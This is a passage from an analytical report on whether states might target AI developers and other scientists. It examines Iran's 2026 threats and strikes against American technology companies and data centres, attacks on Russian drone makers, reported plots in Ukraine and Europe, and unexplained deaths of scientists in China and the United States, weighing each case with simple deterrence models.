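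The purpose of the work differs too, though less neatly than it first appears. A neutron initiator has few uses outside a weapon, while the same AI model may write software, assist doctors and help to plan a military operation. This should make it harder to justify killing the people who build it. But several of the dead Iranians also did research with civilian uses, and Rehman notes that this did not save them. Physics World likens the work of Iran's scientists to research in AI, quantum technology or genetics elsewhere, and warns of what rivals might do if such killings became normal. (The laws that protect scientists in peace and war are a separate matter, treated later.)

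AI's general usefulness also makes it harder to assure developers that they will be safe if they comply. Israel's warnings in 2025 concerned a particular activity, so an Iranian physicist who avoided nuclear weapons work had some reason to hope for safety. An AI developer often cannot avoid work with military uses, because research that improves a commercial product may also improve a military one. A state that wanted to threaten AI developers and still leave them a way to comply would have to tell them to stop working on advanced AI altogether.

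The analogy between nuclear scientists and AI researchers is weakest on knowledge, because AI researchers have published much of what they know and companies have released many models for anyone to download. If an attacker kills the maker of a trained model, others can still copy and study it. The pool of talent is also larger than a weapons programme's. Rehman cites estimates that Chinese universities train about half of the world's top AI researchers and American ones about 18 per cent. For a country with so many specialists, losing one would probably matter little to the national effort.

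On the other hand, leading companies keep their newest methods secret, and the engineers who run very large training projects have tacit knowledge, much as centrifuge engineers do. A short delay could also be worth more in AI than in nuclear weapons, because AI companies compete over leads of a few months, while losing a few months hardly changes an Iranian programme that has lasted for decades. An attacker would still have to guess whose absence would cause a delay, and in such a fast-changing field it could easily repeat the Allies' mistake about Heisenberg and choose the most famous person.

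Rehman writes that American officials, too, might reluctantly have to return to methods from their own past, such as the plot against Heisenberg, if a hostile power were clearly ahead in building artificial general intelligence. He is one analyst and does not speak for the government. But foreign officials can read such arguments, and they may conclude that their own researchers would be at risk even if their government never harmed an American one.

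## Iran's threat against American technology companies in 2026

Rehman's prediction that a state might come to see AI developers as legitimate targets partly came true in 2026. On 31 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies and threatened to destroy their facilities in the Middle East if the United States and Israel kept killing Iranian officials. This is a rare case of a state threatening AI companies because of what it believes their technology does. It was not a threat of covert attack, since the Guards made it openly, during a war, and aimed it mainly at buildings.

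### The threat and its background

The war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes across Iran. The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the commander of the Guards, Mohammad Pakpour. A later attack killed Ali Larijani, the country's security chief. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at Gulf states allied with the United States.

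Within days, Iranian drones had also damaged data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models and other online services. Amazon announced that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Chan, 2026). According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, it is highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. Afterwards, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

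The statement of 31 March added a condition and a deadline. According to *Iran Guards say will target US tech firms if more leaders killed* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Business Recorder, the Guards said that from 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April the companies should expect to lose their "relevant units" in exchange for every assassination in Iran. Quartz quotes a blunter version: "From now on, for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed." Iran had no means of destroying a company such as Apple, but it could carry out the first version of the threat by wrecking an office in Dubai.

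*IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) gives the full list of 18 companies. It included the chip makers Nvidia and Intel, the hardware makers Apple, Cisco, Dell and HP, and the software and internet companies Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Palantir. The other six were Boeing, GE, Tesla, the bank JP Morgan, Spire Solution and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. The list omitted OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, although Iran had already hit Amazon. G42's inclusion suggests that Iran thought the UAE was sharing intelligence with the United States and Israel.

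The Guards seem to have threatened physical strikes. They advised employees to leave their workplaces immediately to save their lives, and urged everyone living within a kilometre to evacuate. Those warnings would make little sense before a cyberattack, which is how some outlets, such as TechCentral.ie (2026), described the threat.

The Guards justified the threat by saying that American technology and AI companies were the "main element in designing and tracking assassination targets". Software can help a military identify and find an official it wants to kill by searching far more images, messages and location records than human analysts could read. The accusation fits some of the companies much better than others. Palantir sells data analysis to Western armed forces and intelligence agencies and, according to bne IntelliNews, was widely reported to have supplied targeting and battlefield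 analysis in this war. Nvidia's chips run much of the world's AI, but a chip maker usually knows little about what a particular customer computes. It is even less clear how Tesla or a bank would have helped choose targets.

### After the deadline

Polskie Radio's *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran after threat* (2026) reports that an unnamed White House official told Reuters the military was ready to curtail any attack, and pointed to a 90 per cent fall in Iranian missile and drone attacks. The American embassy in Saudi Arabia took the danger more seriously and urged citizens to seek shelter and stay away from windows. When reporters asked President Trump whether the threat worried him, he replied, "No. They don't have much left to threaten" (The Nation Thailand, *IRGC threatens US firms in the Middle East*, 2026). Intel, the first of the named companies to respond publicly,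 said it was taking steps to protect its workers and facilities (The Free Press Journal, *Intel Responds To Iran Threat To US Tech Firms*, 2026).

The killings continued. On 1 April, the day of the deadline, an air strike in Tehran wounded the former foreign minister Kamal Kharazi and killed his wife. It was not clear at first whether he was the target (Arab Times, *Former Iranian Foreign Minister Reportedly Wounded in Airstrike; Wife Killed*, 2026). He later died of his injuries, and Iranian state media called the strike a deliberate attack on his home (Rudaw, 2026). On 6 April a strike killed Majid Khademi, the Guards' intelligence chief. Israel confirmed that it had killed him and vowed to target Iran's leaders "one by one" (Shaw, *Iran war*, 2026).

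Iran did attack technology sites, though not in the way it had announced. *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services In First Strike* (Kanchwala, 2026) described missile damage to servers at a telecommunications site in Bahrain that housed Amazon equipment. The report is timestamped 3.37 p.m. Indian time on 1 April, more than six hours before the deadline in Tehran. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported that a person familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Amazon's operations had been damaged.

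The next day the Guards presented the Bahrain attack as punishment for ignoring their warnings. Iran International's *Iran’s IRGC says it targeted Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) quotes their statement that they had destroyed the centre in a "first action" against "spy and terrorist technology companies". Unless there was a second strike that evening, the Guards carried out this punishment before their deadline had passed, and started with Amazon, which was not on their list.

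They also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* reports that the city's media office called this fake news, but confirmed a day later that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building, injuring no one. The debris could have come from a failed attack on Oracle or from a weapon aimed at another target.

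Reports of these strikes mention no injured technology company employees, but the Bahraini ministry released no casualty details. Most of the people who design these companies' AI systems work far from the Gulf, so Iran was mainly threatening property and local staff.

A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April, a week after the deadline, and the United States extended it indefinitely on 21 April. Nothing suggests that the threat to the companies led to the ceasefire. Washington and Tehran were then arguing over the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route that Iran had blocked, and over Trump's threats to bomb Iranian power plants. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but fighting resumed in July. According to Kommersant's *Иран пригрозил США ударами по дата-центрам в случае новой войны* (2026), the last exchange of strikes was in early September.

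### Testing the threat

The threat failed by its own terms, since Israel killed another senior commander within a week. Some of the conditions for deterrence were missing, even though Iran had several advantages that a covert attacker lacks. It wanted the credit, so attribution was not a problem, and it had already shown that it could hit the kind of building it was threatening.

The demand to "stop assassinating Iranians" was much more specific than a warning against "malign influence". It was still vague, because air strikes were killing people in Iran every day and someone had to decide which of those deaths were assassinations. For a time, for example, outsiders could not tell whether Kharazi had been the target or a bystander. The demand was even less clear about what the companies themselves had to do. Palantir could in principle have withdrawn software from the campaign, but Nvidia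 could not recall chips it had sold years earlier, and Tesla may have had nothing to withdraw.

Iran was also trying to stop an Israeli campaign that was already under way. Strategists usually call this compellence and consider it harder than deterrence in the strict sense, because the other side must visibly change course. A government that has never attacked a rival's leaders can keep leaving them alone without admitting that a threat influenced it. But if Israel had halted its campaign on 1 April, it would have publicly given way to the Guards.

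Trump was too dismissive of Iran's capability. Iran's attacks had fallen sharply, but a few drones can put a data centre out of service, and air defences also have to protect many other targets. However, Iran could not have sustained the exchange it threatened, in which it would destroy a company's facilities for each person killed, because the American and Israeli campaign was killing officials faster than Iran was hitting technology sites.

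The earlier attacks on Amazon made it believable that Iran would hit something, but the Guards then weakened their own threat by apparently exaggerating the results. In April they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's centre in Bahrain. In July they claimed to have destroyed the core of Amazon's data centre there, as w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reported, while Amazon's public status page offered no confirmation. Amazon may have rebuilt quickly or had more than one site, but the simplest explanation is that at least one claim was false. Repeatedly claiming more than anyone can confirm makes it hard for the other side to judge how seriously to take a threat.

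The weakest part of the threat was its implied assurance that Iran would spare the companies if the killings stopped. Iran had already hit Amazon in early March, four weeks before it offered those terms. On 3 April a spokesman for the Guards published a video threatening Stargate, a $30 billion data centre campus for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, this time if the United States bombed Iran's power and desalination plants (Small Wars Journal (2026)). The July strike, if it happened, was retaliation for an attack on an unfinished nuclear power station. An executive who read these statements would reasonably conclude that Iran would attack the company's buildings whenever the war got worse, even if the killings stopped.

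### Why threatening companies rarely restrains states

Even a better threat would have faced the problem that the companies Iran was threatening did not command the aircraft. It had to hope that harm to the companies would matter to the governments that did. The rule given earlier can be adapted to show how much gets lost on the way. Suppose a government gains V by continuing the killings. For a government that weighs costs and benefits, the threat works only if

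w × (p − q) × L > V

where L is the companies' loss if Iran strikes them, p the chance of a strike if the killings continue, q the chance of a strike even if they stop, and w the share of the companies' loss that the government treats as its own.

In an invented example with L = 100, p = 0.8, q = 0.5, w = 0.2 and V = 25, the government loses 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 by continuing, far less than the 25 it gains. If Iran could give a perfect assurance, q would fall to 0 and the loss would rise to 16, still less than the gain. The threat would deter the government only if it treated more than about 31 per cent of the companies' loss as its own with that assurance, or more than about 83 per cent without it. Israel's share was presumably very small, since the threatened companies were nearly all American and most of their exposed sites were in Arab countries.

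Large technology firms have some influence over governments because they lobby them, fund campaigns and supply services that armies rely on. But a company that withdrew those services because an enemy had threatened it would risk its contracts and its reputation at home, and a competitor might take over the work. It would also have no good way to prove to Iran that it had stopped helping, since the relevant contracts are usually secret. Threats may even push companies closer to their governments, because only a government can shoot down drones.

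The threat may have made more sense as pressure on the Gulf states. *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉* (Wen, 2026) reports an argument that Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, made to Al Jazeera. He said a later Iranian warning about data centres was aimed at Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha as well as Washington, to make them urge the United States not to attack again. These governments have staked part of their economic future on AI and have better access to an American president than Iran does. They also have more to lose, because they present themselves to investors as calm places in a troubled region. But earlier in the year, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain responded to Iranian attacks on their territory by attacking Iran. Data centres were only a small part of what Iran had hit there, so this is a loose test of Krieg's idea, but it shows that pressure on a third party can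 bring that party into the war.

In late November the Iranian news agency Mehr published an AI-generated video of Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX offices exploding (iefimerida.gr, *«Μετάνοια ή καταστροφή»*, 2026). A video from a news agency commits a government to much less than an official statement does. Three days later Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that if the United States resumed its strikes, Iran would hit American data centres in the region and cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". He added that no American family's investments would escape (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). Rezaei was trying to raise both L and w in the formula, because a president may find a falling stock market harder to ignore than one company's repair bill. Voters had just punished Trump's party in the midterm elections, partly over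 the war's economic effects.

The November threat was better designed than the one in March. The United States could comply by continuing not to strike Iran, and everyone would know if American strikes resumed. Rezaei probably exaggerated the economic damage, since the data centres in the Gulf are a small part of the American AI industry. A day before the threat, Trump had told the news site Axios that nobody should attack Iran again until Israel had a stable government, a reason unrelated to data centres. Rezaei had made a similar warning in October, so his threats could have influenced Washington, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

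The companies have not left. Microsoft, which was on the March list, promised in September to invest more than $10 billion in the Middle East by 2030. According to a Reuters report that Wen cites, the war has led the UAE to consider replacing large campuses with scattered data centres, and adding air defences and underground protection. These measures are a form of deterrence by denial, but they protect equipment better than staff, who still live and travel outside the data centres.

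Threats against people have continued separately. In October two senior Iranian officials told the *New York Times* that Iran was preparing to harm American diplomats and government officials, according to Israel National News' *Iranian officials* (2026). The report does not indicate that the plans included AI developers. But the Guards' March statement treated a company as deserving attack because its software helps to find people, and someone could easily apply the same reasoning to the engineer who wrote the software.

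### The killing of Saeed Shamghadri

Such an argument depends on knowing the purpose of a person's work, and outsiders often can't be sure of it. On 23 March 2026 an air strike in the American and Israeli campaign hit the Tehran home of Saeed Shamghadri, an associate professor of control engineering at Iran University of Science and Technology. It killed him and two of his children and brought down a wing of the eight-storey building. The strike was an open act of war, like Israel's killing of nuclear scientists in June 2025, and no evidence links his death to the Guards' statement eight days later.

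Some reports described Shamghadri as a missile expert, while others said he worked on air defence or on AI. All three could be true. Control engineering is the study of how to make a machine behave as intended when conditions change, and the same mathematics can keep an airliner level, a factory robot steady or a missile on course. In January 2025 he and two colleagues published a method for detecting and classifying drones with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. A journalist could fairly call that AI research because of its method or air defence research because of its most obvious use, though an airport could also use it.

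The paper shows what he knew how to do, but not whether he worked for the armed forces, and a missile specialist might have published nothing on missiles. The people who described him afterwards also had their own motives. His university condemned the attack, and colleagues appealed to academics abroad to speak out. Some Israeli media defended the killing, arguing that Iran had turned science into a weapon. Neither account establishes what he did, which may affect whether he kept a civilian's protection in war.

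This uncertainty weakens restraint in two ways. First, an attacker can describe almost any engineer as a weapons developer after the fact, which limits the damage to its reputation, and outsiders will seldom be able to prove it wrong. Second, even a researcher who avoids military work may be at risk if a foreign intelligence service judges people by what their published methods could do. Many AI researchers have published work on recognising objects in images, and most of them have probably never considered its military uses.

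## Attacks on drone makers in Russia and Ukraine

The purpose of a military drone maker's work is usually clear to outsiders, unlike that of Shamghadri's. In the summer of 2026, attackers badly wounded two drone makers in Russia within a week, while authorities in Ukraine and Germany reported plots against others in the arms industry. Whoever ordered the attacks in Russia did not say so at the time, which makes them more like a covert attack on AI developers than Iran's public threat was, although they happened during an open war. They are also relevant to the idea that two enemies who can each attack the other's developers may both decide to leave them alone, which the Iranian cases did not test well.

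### Two attacks in Russia

On 29 July 2026 a gunman shot and wounded Andrey Cherezov in Tula, a city south of Moscow. Cherezov headed a company called the Russian Air Transport Laboratory and was the chief designer of its Ovod ("gadfly") drones. Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, reported that the gunman was still at large. The Moscow newspaper Izvestia described Cherezov's condition as serious but stable and reported that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had joined the investigation.

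Late on 4 August, a car explosion near Yekaterinburg badly wounded Vladimir Tkachuk, head of the drone maker Uraldronzavod, and killed his driver. KSL's *Russian drone factory director badly injured in car explosion*, an Associated Press report, adds that a message on Tkachuk's Telegram channel called it an attempt on his life.

Russian authorities have blamed Ukraine for many attacks on officers and public figures since 2022, but they did not immediately do so in these cases. Cherezov's company told reporters that it linked the shooting to his work in the war zone and suspected "Ukrainian terrorist groups", according to the state news site Vesti, which quoted no evidence. CBS News' *Russian drone factory director seriously injured in car explosion* (2026) noted that the state news agencies did not at first suggest who was responsible for the explosion. None of this early coverage mentions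 an arrest, or a claim of responsibility or denial from Kyiv.

Ukraine is still the most plausible sponsor. It has attacked Russian officers before, and two attempts on drone makers in one week are unlikely to be a coincidence. But both men ran young companies that had grown quickly on war work, so a business dispute could explain either attempt, and no public evidence rules that out.

Izvestia ran its report under a headline about "murderous sanctions", because the European Union had put Cherezov's company on a sanctions list six days before the shooting. The timing is weak evidence that the listing led to the attack, since planning had probably begun before the list appeared. Still, the Iranian scientist Abbasi-Davani made a similar complaint in 2011, and it has some merit, because a published sanctions list shows everyone which people and firms a government thinks matter.

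### Reported plots against Ukrainians

There is much less evidence of attacks on Ukrainian specialists than some headlines suggest. *Moscow, Kyiv assassins hunt weapons bosses* (Bussey, 2026) presented the killings as a contest between two sides, but according to a summary by the Ukrainian site ForUA, its examples were the two attacks in Russia and two alleged Russian plots in Germany. None of these examples involved a covert attack that killed or injured a Ukrainian drone maker.

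Ukrainian authorities have reported stopping some plots. On 26 August, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) and the police announced that they had prevented the murder of the head of a defence company in the Kyiv region, 24 Kanal reported. Police in Poland detained a Ukrainian citizen who investigators think may have been acting for Russian intelligence, according to DSnews. In September, the SBU accused a worker at a drone plant in western Ukraine of helping the FSB prepare a missile strike on the plant. According to ForUA, the FSB hoped to learn from him when the most people would be there. UNN reported that he could face life in prison.

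A missile strike on a factory is an open attack, even if spies help to prepare it. But if the SBU's account is right, Russia wanted to kill the staff as well as wreck the machines. The accusations need to be tested in court, because they come from one side in the war, which has strong reason to publicise the plots it says it stopped. However, the lack of known Ukrainian victims does not show that Russia has held back, since Russia can hit a Ukrainian workshop with a missile and so has less need of an assassin.

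### Did the victims work on AI?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public database of harm involving AI. One entry, *Assassination Attempts Target AI Drone Developers in Russia-Ukraine War*, classifies the attacks as an AI incident because the victims were behind "advanced AI-enabled drone programs". However, an AI system wrote that text, and the OECD warns readers not to take the database's contents as its official view.

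The known details of the drones do not support the label. Both men made first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers by hand while watching video from the drone's camera. The Associated Press calls Tkachuk's best-known model, the Upyr ("ghoul"), "cheap and simple", and reports that soldiers liked it for its protection against jamming. Xinhua's *CEO of Russian key drone manufacturer injured in car explosion* (2026) lists the firm's other products, from small drones to heavy-lifting and fixed-wing ones, without mentioning AI. The Russian agency RIA Novosti quotes Cherezov's company as crediting his designs to his combat experience, and it doesn't mention AI either.

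The drones may still contain AI. Some first-person-view drones carry software that recognises a target and keeps steering towards it after jamming cuts the pilot's link, and a manufacturer may prefer not to advertise such a feature. But on the public evidence, neither Cherezov nor Tkachuk was an AI developer in the sense used here. Including database entries like this one in a count of attacks on AI developers would make the count too high.

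AI may become a stronger reason for such attacks. Cameron Chell, the head of the drone maker Draganfly, told Bussey that he expects AI and full autonomy to be the main innovations of the next 18 months and thinks this could lead to more attacks on company leaders. Chell sells drones, and his forecast does not explain what happened in July and August, but it is reasonable. A factory that copies a simple drone can often do without its founder, but it may struggle to replace the few people who understand its targeting software.

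### Why neither side has deterred the other

Russia and Ukraine have been in a full-scale war since February 2022, so each already inflicts most of the harm it can on the other and has little left to threaten. In the rule given earlier, C should therefore include only the harm that retaliation would add to what the victim's side would inflict anyway.

In the first invented example, an attack was worth 50 − 5 − 60 = −15 when retaliation would do the attacker 200 units of harm. Suppose the two countries are at war and the enemy would inflict 180 of those units whether or not the attack happened, so that only 20 depend on it. The expected punishment falls to 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6, and the attack is worth 50 − 5 − 6 = +39. Better attribution would hardly help, because the attack would be worth 50 − 5 − 20 = +25 even if the victim's side were certain to identify the sponsor and retaliate.

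Because the sponsor stands to lose little, an attack can also be worthwhile without achieving much. With the same numbers, it is worthwhile if B, the benefit of success, is more than 22. The original example assumed 100. A sponsor might accept the risk for a few weeks of disruption at one factory.

Chell believes the disruption can be valuable. He argues that drone production is spread over too many sites for an enemy to destroy it all, which makes the leaders the main target. Important upgrades can appear every few weeks, so losing one engineer may soon affect the front. In the version of the interview republished by WHMI, a Michigan radio station, he calls such attacks "a fairly inexpensive, low-risk tactic" with an immediate effect on the battlefield.

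He offers no figures, and the OECD's machine-written entry gives no evidence for its claim that the attacks disrupted drone development. As with Iran's nuclear scientists, it is hard to show that harming experts slows a programme. Uraldronzavod may have kept producing Upyrs at the usual rate while its head was in hospital. The sponsor may still have expected a benefit.

The benefit of attacking Tkachuk may have been psychological rather than a reduction in military production. He ran a pro-war Telegram channel with more than 650,000 subscribers and had shown his drones to President Putin in 2024, so an attack on him would alarm many people who had never heard of his factory. Chell thinks the attacks affect the Russian side more deeply in psychological terms.

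### Has mutual vulnerability produced any restraint?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had good reason not to strike first because neither could avoid retaliation. Drone makers in Russia and Ukraine are similarly vulnerable, so the two countries could in principle reach a tacit truce against attacking them. A simple model of repeated conflict shows the conditions such a truce would require.

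Suppose that in each period a side gains B by attacking the other's developers and loses D if the other attacks its own. If both hold back, both get zero. A side that breaks the truce gains B at once, but from then on both attack, and it gets B − D in every period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a side values the next period compared with the present one. Keeping the truce is then better only if

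δ × D > B

With B = 50 and D = 80, the truce holds if δ is above 0.625. A government that feels secure might have a δ of 0.95. It would keep the truce, because 0.95 × 80 = 76, which is more than 50. A government that thinks the next few months could decide the war might have a δ of 0.5, and it would attack, because 0.5 × 80 is only 40. If B is larger than D, a government would attack however patient it is.

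Russia may depend less on its drone designers than Ukraine does. Chell expects Russia to keep its lead in the number of drones, while Ukraine leads in new designs and tactics. If he is right, Russia could gain more from the loss of Ukrainian designers than it would suffer from the loss of its own, because a country that relies on volume can keep building existing designs. This is only one observer's view, but between any two rivals, the side that depends less on its experts has less reason to refrain from attacking the other side's.

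A truce also requires each side to see whether the other is keeping it. Russia and Ukraine have exchanged prisoners throughout the war, so they can make reciprocal deals while fighting. Each side can verify those exchanges by counting the prisoners it gets back, but it has no similar way to verify that the other's intelligence service has decided not to commit murders. If an ordinary criminal shot a drone maker, the victim's side could mistake the shooting for a violation and end the truce.

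Proving restraint would require evidence that a side had the chance to attack and declined because it feared retaliation. The best evidence would be a record of a cancelled operation. A simultaneous pause by both sides would also suggest restraint, provided that attacks on other people continued and the developers' protection had not improved.

The later attacks in Russia reportedly killed officers, not drone makers. *Russian lieutenant colonel reportedly killed in car explosion in St Petersburg* (York, 2026) describes a death on 27 August, and *Russian colonel reportedly killed in car explosion near St. Petersburg* (Rannou, 2026) describes another on 12 November. If Ukraine was responsible, which it had not confirmed in August, it might have decided to spare developers. But a car bomb had killed an officer responsible for ammunition supplies in June, before either drone maker was attacked,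 so officers were not a new target. Drone makers may also have become harder to reach after August.

Russia has shown less sign of restraint. The SBU reported the plot in the Kyiv region three weeks after the attack on Tkachuk. In October, intelligence officials from five European countries warned that Russia was increasingly targeting people at arms companies, especially those that make drones for Ukraine. *Russia Launches Manhunt for Europe’s Top Defense Executives, FT Reports*, published by the Ukrainian state-supported outlet UNITED24 Media, relays the warning from the *Financial Times*.

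### Countries that are not at war

Those European cases are a better guide to peacetime than the attacks inside Russia, because Russia is not at war with those countries. In December 2025 a foreign intelligence service warned Germany of a possible attack on the head of a Bavarian drone maker that supplies Ukraine. In March 2026 police arrested a Ukrainian man in Spain and a Romanian woman in Germany, whom investigators suspect of watching the company head. According to InternetUA's account of *Die Zeit*'s reporting, German police had detained the Ukrainian man once before but released him before they finished analysing his phones, where they then found signs of possible contacts with Russian intelligence. Prosecutors accuse both suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service, but no court has ruled on the case yet.

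Russia allegedly planned a missile strike in Ukraine but pursued the same aim in Germany through hired outsiders whom it could disown. European officials told the *Financial Times* that Russian military intelligence often works through criminal networks. The prospect of a conflict with NATO seems to have changed the form of Russia's operations more than it has prevented them. The executive came to no harm, and Germany's security services probably deserve much of the credit.

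Some hostile acts against these companies are nonviolent. Myronyshena (2026), in *Cyberattack hits German drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine in late October, company confirms*, reports a cyberattack that the company attributed to the importance of its work for its customers' security. Threats alone can also be expensive. Several arms executives told the *Financial Times* that they had increased their personal security, and one company moved its production to another part of Western Europe. A small firm may struggle to afford such measures, so a sponsor can gain even from a failed plot.

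The punishment has been mild. On 15 September the United States charged five people with working for a Russian intelligence network that allegedly planned killings and sabotage in countries that support Ukraine. *US charges 5 suspects linked to alleged Russian assassination, sabotage network* (Nowakowsky, 2026) reports that the network's alleged targets in the United States were Russian dissidents, and that all five suspects were still at large. The charges carry up to 20 years in prison, but a suspect who stays in Russia will probably never serve a sentence. The charges put the accusation on public record but add little to the sanctions the Russian state already faces.

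The United States and China, or any other AI rivals at peace, have far more left to lose than Russia and Ukraine. A first killing between them would itself be a major escalation, and the victim's government could still impose nearly all its penalties. In the worked example, almost all of C would depend on the attack, and a calculating attacker would still face −15. This protection would weaken quickly if the rivals went to war for another reason. It would also weaken after the first few killings, since each round of retaliation would leave less to threaten next time.

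## Unexplained deaths of scientists in China and the United States

The attacks on drone makers in Russia left little doubt that someone had tried to kill the victims. Deterrence is harder when it is unclear whether a death was an attack. In April 2026 the American government began to review the deaths and disappearances of people connected with nuclear and space research, while news outlets reported a series of early deaths among Chinese defence scientists. No public evidence shows that a foreign state harmed anyone in either group. In such cases a government may punish a rival for an accident, or overlook a killing that looks like one.

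### The death of Feng Yanghe

The Chinese case closest to AI is that of Feng Yanghe, who died in a car crash in Beijing on 1 July 2023, aged 38. Feng taught at the National University of Defence Technology. According to the South China Morning Post's *Early deaths of top Chinese AI scientists raise concerns about industry pressures*, he led the teams that developed War Skull I and II, AI systems that the Chinese army uses to simulate joint operations.

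His funeral committee published an obituary ten days later. *Top Military Expert Feng Yanghe Dies Unexpectedly While 'Carrying out Major Mission'* reports that some people on Chinese social media complained that the authorities did too little to protect important experts, while others asked whether the crash was really an accident.

NDTV's *2 Giants, 20 Scientists* gives more specific reasons for doubt. According to state reports, the crash happened at about 2.35 a.m., when Feng was returning from a meeting. His work included simulations of a conflict over Taiwan. A government-affiliated science site described him as "sacrificed while performing official duties", and he is buried at Babaoshan, a cemetery usually reserved for the Communist Party elite and people the state wants to honour. A researcher who follows the Chinese military told Newsweek that the hour was very odd, and that nobody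 would normally use the word "sacrificed" for the victim of a road accident.

The wording is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Feng worked at a military university and China's military pension rules use much the same phrase for service members who die in accidents on duty. An honoured burial is equally consistent with an accident, since the state would want to honour a valued specialist however he died. The hour suggests that he worked late, and tired drivers often crash at night. According to the obituary, he was on his way to a "major mission" rather than returning from a meeting, but officials could have used both phrases for the same trip.

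These reports cite no crash investigation, post-mortem or witness, so outsiders can't rule out murder but have no positive evidence of it. The Chinese government may know much more. Its private conclusion matters more for deterrence than the public's uncertainty, because the government would decide whether to retaliate.

### Illness and overwork

NDTV lists nine Chinese scientists, including Feng, who died between 2018 and March 2026. Three died after an illness or medical emergency and at least two in car crashes. Several of the other causes are undisclosed or vague. Their fields ranged from hypersonic flight and drones to chemistry. The researcher who spoke to Newsweek thought hypersonics and military AI seemed overrepresented, but accepted that some of the cases could be "complete accidents".

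The South China Morning Post compiled a separate list of five AI experts who died young between 2022 and 2025. Three died of illness and one of altitude sickness. The fifth was Feng, the only person on both lists. Tang Xiaoou, who founded the AI company SenseTime and was probably the best known of all these people in the AI industry, is on the newspaper's list but not on NDTV's list of mysterious deaths. The lists differ so much because the newspaper was interested in the pressures of AI work, while NDTV's list concerned military secrets.

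Overwork plausibly explains some of the illnesses. Times Higher Education's *‘Worrying pattern’ of early deaths among Chinese scientists* (2025) reports that one database recorded at least 76 deaths of researchers under 60 in 2025 by late November, compared with 44 in all of 2024. The widow of a Zhejiang University researcher who died of a brain haemorrhage at 47 wrote that he had worked 319 days between March 2024 and January 2025. The legal limit for that period was 183 days. Futao Huang, who studies higher education at Hiroshima University, blames age limits on talent schemes, state projects with tight milestones, and promotion systems that depend on publications and grants.

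But these figures can't show that overwork is killing more researchers. The database relies on publicly reported cases and includes only a small share of deaths, and Huang calls the data incomplete. If China had just one million researchers under 60, and only one in 1,000 died each year, there would be 1,000 deaths a year. The rise from 44 to 76 known cases could easily come from universities and journalists reporting more deaths.

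### The American list

The American list grew out of online speculation about William Neil McCasland, a retired Air Force general who disappeared from his home in New Mexico in February 2026. He had commanded the Air Force Research Laboratory, and some people linked his disappearance to secret knowledge of UFOs. Others then searched for more scientists who had died or gone missing.

On 20 April two Republican congressmen, James Comer and Eric Burlison, asked four federal agencies for briefings. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer & Burlison Seek Information on Missing Nuclear and Rocket Scientists* refers to "at least ten" people connected to nuclear secrets or rocket technology, but calls the reports about them unconfirmed. None of these people was known mainly for work on AI.

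Comer's public statements were less cautious. He called a coincidence "very unlikely" (Gioino, 2026, *‘Something sinister could be happening’*). He later told NewsNation that the "usual suspects", such as China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, were under scrutiny, but conceded that "it could be a coincidence" (Axios, *What to know about the missing scientists alarming Congress*). Chris Swecker, a former FBI official, said the cases were consistent with how several foreign powers operate. They are also consistent with ordinary deaths and disappearances.

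Several cases had good explanations before the committee wrote its letters. The gunman who killed the physicist Nuno Loureiro in December 2025 had studied with him in Portugal and had also killed two students at Brown University. At the end of April the FBI announced that the gunman had acted alone and that the murder had no link to terrorism. Police had arrested a suspect in the fatal shooting of the astrophysicist Carl Grillmair. Axios reported that the suspect was a neighbour with a history of erratic behaviour.

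Families objected to the speculation. Michael Hicks, who studied comets and asteroids at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, died in 2023, and his daughter said his medical problems were known. In *At least 10 people tied to sensitive US research have died*, she told Chen, Stambaugh and Boyette that no federal agency had contacted her. The family of a woman on the list asked people to remember that "scientists die also".

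### What the review found

The FBI led the review, with help from the Departments of Energy and War and local police. The FBI's director said the bureau would look for links to classified information and foreign actors. In mid-April, President Trump promised answers within a week and a half. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News that his department had not "found anything alarming yet" (Fortune (2026)). NASA said that nothing related to the agency indicated a threat to national security.

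On 30 April Trump told reporters, "There's not much of a connection" (LatestLY's *‘Not Much of a Connection’*). He had received a briefing and promised a full report, according to Particle.news's *Trump Says Review Finds Little Connection in Scientist Deaths and Disappearances*. Straight Arrow News' *FBI probes deaths, disappearances of scientists tied to US research* reports that investigators had found no evidence linking the cases.

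Neither the FBI nor the committee is known to have published a final finding by early December 2026. The nearest thing to an outcome is Trump's remark, which is only his summary of a briefing. McCasland was still missing in November. The review may have found nothing worth publishing, but a formal conclusion with reasons would have done more to end the speculation.

### How a list of suspicious deaths grows

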